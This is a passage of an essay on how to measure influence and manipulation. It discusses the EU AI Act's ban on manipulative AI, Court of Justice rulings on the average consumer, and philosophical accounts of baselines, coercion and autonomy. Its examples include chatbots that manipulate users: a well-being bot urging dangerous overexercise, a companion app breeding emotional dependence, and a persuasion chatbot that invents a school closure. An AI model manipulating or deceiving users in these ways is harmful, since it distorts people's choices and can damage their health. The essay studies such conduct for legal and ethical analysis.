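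The answer affects how much influence a practice can have. A perfectly rational borrower would have seen that the insurance was optional, so presenting the contracts together could not have changed her decision. In its ruling of 14 November 2024, the Court held, without mentioning *homo economicus*, that cognitive biases (predictable errors of judgement) can impair the average consumer's decisions. But the risk of a bias is not enough to make a practice unfair. Hinrichs and De Hert report that it must be "duly established" that the practice materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour in the specific situation.

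According to IPPT's summary of the judgment, *CJEU* (2025), the Court also held that offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not always unfair, even without a cooling-off period. Once an authority has established that a practice is unfair, it may require such a period, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well. The blog post *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) points out that the Court called the bank's practice "framing", a word that normally refers to a bias, not to something a company does.

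The seven-day gap would have produced its own baseline, the share of borrowers who came back for the insurance. But returning takes effort, so some borrowers who wanted the insurance would not have come back. The gap therefore favours not buying, just as signing both contracts at once favours buying, and neither arrangement shows what borrowers wanted independently of how the bank asked them.

### Proof about a group or a person

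Under the AI Act, the authorities that check products on the market consider the "average" individual in the group that a system targets. The European Commission recognizes that this may not work when a system tailors its manipulation to each user, or when it harms a particularly vulnerable group. Authorities may then look at specific individuals. They again face Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference, because they can't observe both the decision a person made and the one that person would otherwise have made.

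The Commission avoids the problem by requiring a likely effect instead of a proven one. There must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the behaviour, based on an objective assessment of the circumstances, scientific knowledge and any available information about the system's real-life effects. AI persuasion trials could provide some of this evidence, although their results would still depend on what the control group did.

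One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle. It exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies even if the provider did not intend any of this, as long as it could reasonably expect some users to follow this advice, which they would not otherwise have done, and to suffer a heart attack or another serious health problem.

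The example assumes the counterfactual, though a keen runner might have trained too hard anyway. The authority does not have to rule this out for each runner, because it is judging what such advice is likely to do to some users. That prediction about a type of conduct is much easier to defend than a claim about why one man collapsed.

Outside events count in the provider's favour if it could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled them. The Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of something in his personal life. This test excludes only some of the changes that a natural-drift baseline would, because it depends on what the provider could have known.

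### Persuasion without a baseline

The European Commission separates lawful persuasion from manipulation mainly by method. A persuader is open about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information, and lets people weigh it for themselves. Manipulation is usually covert and exploits biases or psychological weaknesses. For example, a company may analyse customers' emotions with their knowledge to give them better support, but it is manipulating them if it secretly reads their emotions to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

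Someone can apply this test without estimating how far anyone's views moved. But the Commission blurs the distinction when it adds that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, because an honest salesman can talk someone into a bad purchase, and that would still be persuasion in the ordinary sense.

Consent and consequences also matter. In the Commission's examples, a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if users know about them and freely agree. A therapeutic chatbot that uses such techniques to help people quit smoking falls outside the ban because its users' temporary discomfort is not significant harm and the benefits to their health outweigh it. The chatbot could have a large effect on behaviour, so the size of an influence does not decide whether it is unlawful.

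### The rule in December 2026

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published its guidelines two days later, and they have been available in all the EU's official languages since July 2025, according to the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports the European Commission's announcement that enforcement of the prohibitions, including the one on manipulation, would begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share responsibility for enforcement. From the same date, chatbots must tell users that they are talking to an AI. The Commission expects these notices to reduce deception but accepts that a system could distort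 people's behaviour despite them.

In June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments intended to simplify compliance with the Act while keeping its main provisions. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that this ban took effect on 2 December as points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5(1). The manipulation ban comes first on the Commission's current list of nine prohibited practices.

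### Harm and wants that build up slowly

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) criticised the draft's approach to proving harm, arguing that harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to cross a threshold. It contrasted the draft with the law on intimate partner violence, which increasingly considers the underlying pattern as well as single events. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), which discusses chatbots, still expects significant harm to be difficult to prove.

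The final text and the guidelines address part of this. The Article now covers harm to groups, and the European Commission tells authorities to consider cumulative effects. It recognizes that psychological harm may appear slowly, and gives the example of a companionship app that makes its users emotionally dependent. But the longer a harm takes to develop, the more other causes an authority has to consider.

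Slow changes in what people want are harder to fit into the law. Suppose a video app spends two years giving a man a taste for risky share trading. He then reads every warning and opens a trading account. His decision is well informed by the standards of his new tastes, even though he would not have made it two years earlier. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed that the ban should cover the manipulation of preferences as well as behaviour.

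Defenders of the present text can reply that an informed decision includes knowing how the AI system may have affected one's behaviour, so the man was not fully informed unless he knew what the app had done. The Commission also says that impairment can affect how people form opinions and beliefs. These points cover a man who would change his mind if he learned of the app's influence, but not one who learns of it and is glad of his new hobby.

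Extending the ban to influence over preferences would require a standard that the law does not have. Under the law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, but there is no standard for how much that consumer should want to trade shares. An authority can compare what a person knows with what the average consumer would know, but to judge what the person should have wanted, it would have to choose a baseline, such as their earlier preferences, the preferences they would have formed using a rival app, or an ideal of its own.

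### Who has to show it

The law can reach a verdict without a neutral baseline when it has a standard person to judge by. The Court of Justice described the average consumer as reasonably observant and circumspect so that national courts could judge commercial practices by the same test, not because it had found that people are like this. The test may still give different results in different countries, because judges have wide discretion over how the average consumer would react. Hinrichs and De Hert expect this, and think the Court has set a high threshold for cases based on cognitive biases.

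When it is unclear what a person would otherwise have decided, the company benefits, because an authority has to show that the conditions for a prohibition hold. The European Commission also wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly because they carry the highest fines. The company is best placed to run an experiment on its own users. If it never tests its chatbot, an authority will have no damaging results to find. But not testing weakens the company's defence, because the Commission considers whether a provider took reasonable steps to prevent harm, and prior testing is one of them.

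## Does the lack of a neutral baseline rule out a principled measure?

European authorities can judge manipulation without a neutral baseline because the law gives them a standard person, the average consumer. A sceptic can reply that lawmakers could have described a different standard person and got different verdicts, so the verdicts do not show how much influence anyone really had. In steps, the sceptic's argument is:

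1. A measure of influence over wants or beliefs needs a baseline.
2. Every available baseline either is itself a product of influence or rests on a value judgment.
3. A principled measure needs a neutral baseline, meaning one that is neither.
4. Therefore, there is no principled measure of influence.

The philosopher Galen Strawson defends a similar conclusion about freedom. His *Freedom and Belief* (1986) holds that free action is conceptually impossible, as John Christman notes in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, his reason is that nobody chooses the self that does the choosing. Other writers accept part of the sceptic's case. Bradshaw's complaint about a "barren, asocial arena" was about Lukes's theory, not measurement in general. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani agree that no baseline for a social media feed is neutral, but still recommend a relative measure.

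### What the premises show

Any measure of the size of an influence needs a baseline, because influence is a difference between two states. Augenblick and Rabin's movement test needs no outside baseline, but it measures how well someone updates her beliefs, not how far other people moved those beliefs.

The second premise is also true, but the influences behind a baseline undermine the measure less than the sceptic suggests. In a randomized trial of a chatbot, parents and newspapers have shaped the treated and control groups in the same way, so their effects are on both sides of the subtraction. If the treated group ends at 60 and the control group at 50, the chatbot added 10 points for people with that upbringing. The result is sound for the town where the trial was run, though it may not hold in a town with different newspapers.

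The problem arises when the influencer being measured has also shaped the baseline, as on X, where users kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. Researchers can often reduce this contamination without finding people whom nothing has influenced.

The third premise is the weakest, because "neutral" can mean several things. No baseline for a person's wants is free of both influence and value judgments. But a baseline can be fair to the parties in a dispute if researchers give reasons for it, set it before they see the results and apply it to everyone alike. A sceptic may say that this is too little to make a measure principled, since two careful researchers could meet these conditions and still report different figures.

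### Stating the comparison

One answer is that influence is relative, as speed is. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100 is moving at 105 relative to the track. Both 5 and 105 are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Ana's figures convert in the same way. Her influence is +20 measured from a baseline of 40 and +2 measured from a baseline of 58, so the results differ by 18 points, as the baselines do.

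Schaffer gave this answer a general form in his 2005 paper *Contrastive Causation*, which defends the four-place causal claim. The test of such a claim is whether the alternative effect would have followed if the alternative cause had happened.

Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* describes a railway switch with three settings. One sends the train down a broken track to disaster, one sends it slowly to the station on the local line, and one sends it there quickly on the express line. Somebody sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive. Choosing local rather than broken caused them to arrive, but choosing local rather than express only caused them to arrive slowly rather than quickly, since they would have arrived either way. Two investigators with different alternatives in mind can therefore disagree about "the cause" while both are right. So can a critic who compares Ana's chatbot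 with her starting point and a manufacturer who compares it with the campaign website.

Some philosophers reject contrasts and defend the traditional view that whether one event caused another doesn't depend on what anyone has in mind. If they are right, there is a plain fact about whether the chatbot influenced Ana. But measuring how much it influenced her still requires a baseline to subtract from 60.

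A more serious problem is that some alternatives are absurd. The lecture slides *Contrastive Causation* (2015), which share the title of Schaffer's paper, give the example of a gardener who naps while the plants die. They would have lived if he had watered them, so his napping rather than watering caused their death. But they would also have lived if the queen had watered them, and nobody blames her. In another example, a speaker's full English breakfast seems to have caused his talk if the alternative was poisoned porridge.

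An influencer can exploit this freedom. If the alternative to the chatbot is a propaganda channel that would have taken Ana to 100, the chatbot's influence is −40. If the alternative is an opposing channel that would have taken her to 0, the influence is +60. By choosing a suitable alternative, the influencer can get any figure in between while openly reporting the baseline.

Schaffer thinks the context of a conversation usually supplies the alternatives, but he says there is no obvious general procedure for recovering them from it. According to *Contrastive Causation*, the context that makes an alternative admissible includes the analyst's own moral commitments, and those commitments matter even when the alternatives are clear. A doctor who induces labour changes only the date of a birth, and people would not normally say she caused the birth. But if the army drafts only men born in the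 second half of the year, and the earlier date spares the child from the draft, people would say she kept him out of the war.

The timing of an influence can matter in the same way. Suppose Ana's support would have drifted to 60 by summer anyway, but the town votes in spring. Compared with natural drift, the chatbot's influence is +10 on voting day and zero in August. Whoever reports the figure has to choose a date, and the vote is a good reason to choose spring.

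Stating the baseline is enough for researchers who want to understand one another. Kanwal and Tran (2026) also rely on this when they let a designer name the reference policy for an AI system. But stating the baseline does not settle a dispute in which the parties want different baselines and somebody has to act. Suppose the town charges the chatbot's manufacturer 1,000 for every point by which the chatbot moves a voter. Using different baselines, the critic asks for 20,000 and the manufacturer offers 2,000. Each can explain how the other reached its figure, but the town still doesn't know which amount to charge.

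### Choosing on moral grounds

The philosopher Robert Nozick faced a similar choice in his 1969 essay *Coercion*, where he wanted to separate threats from offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that the two can have the same form. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but it may be a life-saving offer from a drug company. A threat, unlike an offer, would leave the person worse off than some baseline, which Nozick described as the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

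"Expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. Nozick showed the difference with a slave whose owner beats him every day. The owner says he will not beat the slave tomorrow if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, since the slave can only gain, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should beat him at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one that the person on the receiving end prefers. The slave prefers the moral one, so Nozick counts the proposal as a threat.

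This rule does not carry over well to influence on wants. The owner's proposal changes the slave's options but not his wish to avoid a beating, so the slave can choose between the baselines. When somebody has changed a person's wants, the preference that person would use to choose a baseline may have been changed too. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob the conspiracy theorist would presumably choose whichever baseline made the AI system look harmless. Letting the earlier Bob choose instead gives his original wants authority over all his later ones.

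Michael Gorr, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that if the person's preferences matter when the baselines differ, they should matter in every case. But most workers would prefer to be paid without working, so his view implies that an employer who threatens to fire a shirker is coercing the shirker. Alan Wertheimer uses only a moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be, and it coerces her only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in.

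For influence, a moral baseline can be either what the influencer should have done or what the person should have wanted. The first is much easier to defend. Schaffer uses that kind of baseline in his legal example of a lifeguard who napped while a boy drowned, which Weber and De Bal (2015) discuss in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*. The nap caused the death compared with paying attention, but not compared with wandering off to smoke. A court ignores the second comparison because smoking would also have been a breach of duty. The same reasoning rules out the queen as a cause of the plants' death, since she had no duty to water them.

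Suppose that Ana's chatbot made up the plan to close the school, and that an honest version would have left her at 55. The lie then accounts for 5 of her 60 points, and the town could send a bill for 5,000. Choosing the honest chatbot for the comparison is a moral judgment. But a trial that gave the two versions to similar groups could estimate the 5 points, and people who disagree about the tax could accept the result, which they could not do if the baseline were what Ana ought to think about the tax.

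This baseline leaves out honest influence. An honest chatbot that moved the whole town by 20 points would score zero, which would not reassure anyone who worries about one company having so much power over opinion. Moral definitions of coercion have a similar problem. Kiener's *Coercion* reports the objection that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone just as a robber is, although the officer's threat is legitimate. Another objection is that the measure is circular. If the baseline already includes a judgment that lying is wrong, the 5 points measure only how much difference the lie made and cannot be evidence that lying is wrong.

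The influencer may also have affected which alternatives exist. David Zimmerman gives the example of a destitute person on an island who accepts work for a pittance. If the employer has been preventing islanders from building boats, Zimmerman compares the job with what the person could have had without that interference. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot company bought and closed Ana's local newspaper, the baseline for measuring its influence on her should not be a town without a newspaper. Zimmerman regards his account of coercion as morally neutral, but someone still has to decide which of the employer's actions count as interference.

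Some philosophers would rather keep morality out of the baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout, discusses a drug dealer's regular customer who learns that he must now beat somebody up to get his supply. Nozick treats this as a threat to withhold the drug. The handout compares it with a shop that raises the price of bread after a year, which may be unfair but is not a threat. It favors a morally neutral baseline and describes proposals like the slave owner's as immoral offers. This keeps the description separate from the moral judgment, as Hay wanted to do with power, but leaves open which neutral baseline to use.

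People can also make a moral choice without noticing it. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the United States Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Cass Sunstein's *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) argues that the Court's main mistake in that era was to see the market under the common law as part of nature. As Bernstein (2003) summarizes the argument in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, judges and lawmakers had created the rules of property and contract, but the Court treated those rules as a natural baseline for judging new laws. It therefore saw laws that redistributed wealth as interference, but not the existing distribution. Sunstein later conceded that his article was not a work of legal history, but the general point doesn't depend on what the judges of 1905 were thinking.

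The starting-point baseline can lead to the same mistake. In the judge example, it meant that all the influence counted as the defence lawyer's, for undoing the prosecutor's work. Sunstein's argument shows that using the status quo as a baseline is a choice, and that whoever makes it should defend it like any other.

### Agreement across baselines

Some causal claims don't require choosing a baseline. Weber and De Bal describe guinea pigs whose coat colour depends on a pair of genes. BB and Bb animals are black, and bb animals are white. A white animal would have been black with either of the other pairs, so its genes caused its colour whichever pair is the baseline. A black BB animal would have been white with bb but still black with Bb, so whether its genes caused its colour depends on the baseline. A cautious researcher could make only claims that hold for every reasonable baseline.

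The table applies this to Ana, first as her month actually ended and then as if she had ended it at 75.

| Baseline | Influence if Ana ends at 60 | Influence if she ends at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (40) | +20 | +35 |
| Natural drift (50) | +10 | +25 |
| No interaction (58) | +2 | +17 |
| Idealized reflection (70) | −10 | +5 |

The sign depends on the baseline in the first case but not in the second, where a researcher can say that Ana is 5 to 35 points keener on the tax, depending on which of the four baselines is used. Adding another baseline between 40 and 70 would not change that range. To overturn the positive sign, a critic would have to defend a baseline above 75 as reasonable. The parties still have to agree on which baselines are reasonable, but only at the edges of the range.

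The last row does not measure the chatbot's effect on Ana's support, and the first three all give a positive figure even when she ends at 60. A researcher could therefore say that the chatbot raised her support while leaving open whether this was good for her. Even this modest claim would not have held if the campaign website had been slightly more persuasive.

Comparisons between two influencers can be more secure. Suppose one chatbot would leave Ana at 60 and another would leave her at 75. If b is any baseline, then

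(75 − b) − (60 − b) = 15

and b cancels. A regulator could randomly assign people to the two chatbots and find out which one pushes support higher without an untreated control group. In Schaffer's terms, each chatbot is the other's alternative, so the trial does not show how much either adds to a life without chatbots. The cancelling also works only for a signed difference. Measured by distance alone, the second chatbot takes Ana farther from 40 than the first does (35 points against 20), but leaves her closer to 70 (5 points against 10).

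Carroll and colleagues look for a policy that every possible self prefers to inaction. This requires the same kind of agreement, and often only inaction meets the requirement. A researcher who reports only results that hold under every reasonable baseline will likewise often have nothing to report. This is a serious drawback for small influences on many people. A feed that moves a million voters by 2 points could decide an election, but 2 points may well be less than the gap between two reasonable baselines, so the researcher would miss many influences of this kind.

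### Judging how the change came about

Some theorists of coercion avoid baselines by looking at the coercer instead of the victim. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* says that Nozick's account and those that followed it focus on the person under pressure, and that such accounts typically need a baseline. According to Kiener, Scott Anderson instead defines coercion as using a large difference in power to constrain or alter what another person can do. People can likewise judge influence by how a change came about rather than by its size, as researchers do when they count manipulative cues.

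Nora Ammann takes this approach in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. In one example, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert with a friend who loves the music. He suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and eventually comes to love jazz. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members feel the same. If each went from 10 to 90 on a scale of enthusiasm, the influence measured from the starting point would be +80 in both cases. Most people would still see something wrong in Elsa's case but not in Daniel's, whatever they think of jazz.

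Ammann's explanation is that Daniel directed the process himself and could have stopped at any time, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do either. She calls a change legitimate to the extent that the person determines it and can slow, stop or redirect it. Her third character, Finley, gets hooked on jazz because a recommender system keeps showing videos about it. She finds this case ambiguous because Finley did not set out to learn about jazz and the company's interests shaped the recommendations, but nobody overpowered Finley the way the cult overpowered Elsa. Ammann presents her account as a starting point and does not think self-determination covers everything.

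This approach lets people object to an influence without agreeing on its size or on whether the new want is good. But it can't show which of two legitimate influences had more effect, and it rejects some changes that most people would welcome. Ammann accepts that her test would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful if nobody could back out.

Applying the test reintroduces a counterfactual. Elsa may never try to leave the cult, so an observer has to judge what would have happened if she had. An investigator could sometimes find out directly, for example by offering Finley a way to turn the recommendations off and checking whether it works. But Ammann also holds that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes, and showing that a system has done so requires a baseline for the person's wants. Suppose an assistant suggests only hobbies that resemble those its user already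 has. To say that it stopped him from coming to love the cello, somebody has to estimate what he would have discovered without the assistant.

John Christman's 1991 test makes the counterfactual explicit. He argues that because nobody is self-made, a desire can be a person's own even if other people helped to form it. But her desires aren't her own just because they fit together, since brainwashing could produce a whole life of coherent desires. Mele (1993) quotes Christman's conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and involve no self-deception.

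Christman asks whether Ana would have objected if she had noticed what the chatbot was doing, not what she would think if the chatbot had never existed. She might have objected if it put the school argument first because people who hear that argument first end up more in favor of the tax. In that case, her support is not autonomous, even if she would have reached exactly the same view on her own. Christman refuses to list forbidden techniques, because for any technique he can imagine someone who would autonomously choose it. For example, a woman might pay a hypnotist to make her enjoy running, and a measure that counted manipulative cues would penalize the hypnotist for doing what she wanted.

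Christman's later version of the test, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, is whether the person would reject a trait if she knew how she had acquired it. His example is a committed revolutionary who has suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured. If the torture is the only reason for her devotion, and she would disavow her cause on learning this, she is not autonomous in pursuing it. Someone with a strict upbringing may wish it had been gentler and still accept the character it gave him, in which case he passes the test.

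The imagined reflection must itself be free of distortion. Christman's examples of distorting factors are drugs, torture and an education that severely limits a person's chances to question things. Deciding when strict schooling becomes this limiting still takes a value judgment, though a smaller one than ideal reflection requires, because Christman needs only a minimum standard of clear thinking. Even so, a member of the sect that taught its children to see doubt as a temptation might look back calmly and reject nothing. An observer who thinks the sect's schooling distorts her reflection must then work out what she would say without it. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects that on Christman's account an onlooker may have to do the reflecting on the person's behalf. This is close to Lukes's difficulty with real interests, since the onlooker may be mistaken or have an agenda.

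Researchers can let people do some of this reflecting themselves. After a persuasion trial, they could tell a random half of the participants how the chatbot chose its arguments, then ask everybody's opinion again. If support for a tax stays at 60 in the uninformed half and falls to 56 in the informed half, 4 points of support depend on people not knowing how the chatbot chose its arguments. This measures something close to what Christman cares about, and it needs neither an ideal observer nor a world without chatbots. But the explanation is also an influence, and a hostile explanation might lower support for a tax that people had good reasons to like. Christman gives the example of someone who announces at breakfast that she has been reflecting on her commitment to her partner. Even if the reflection has strengthened her commitment, the announcement may shake the relationship.
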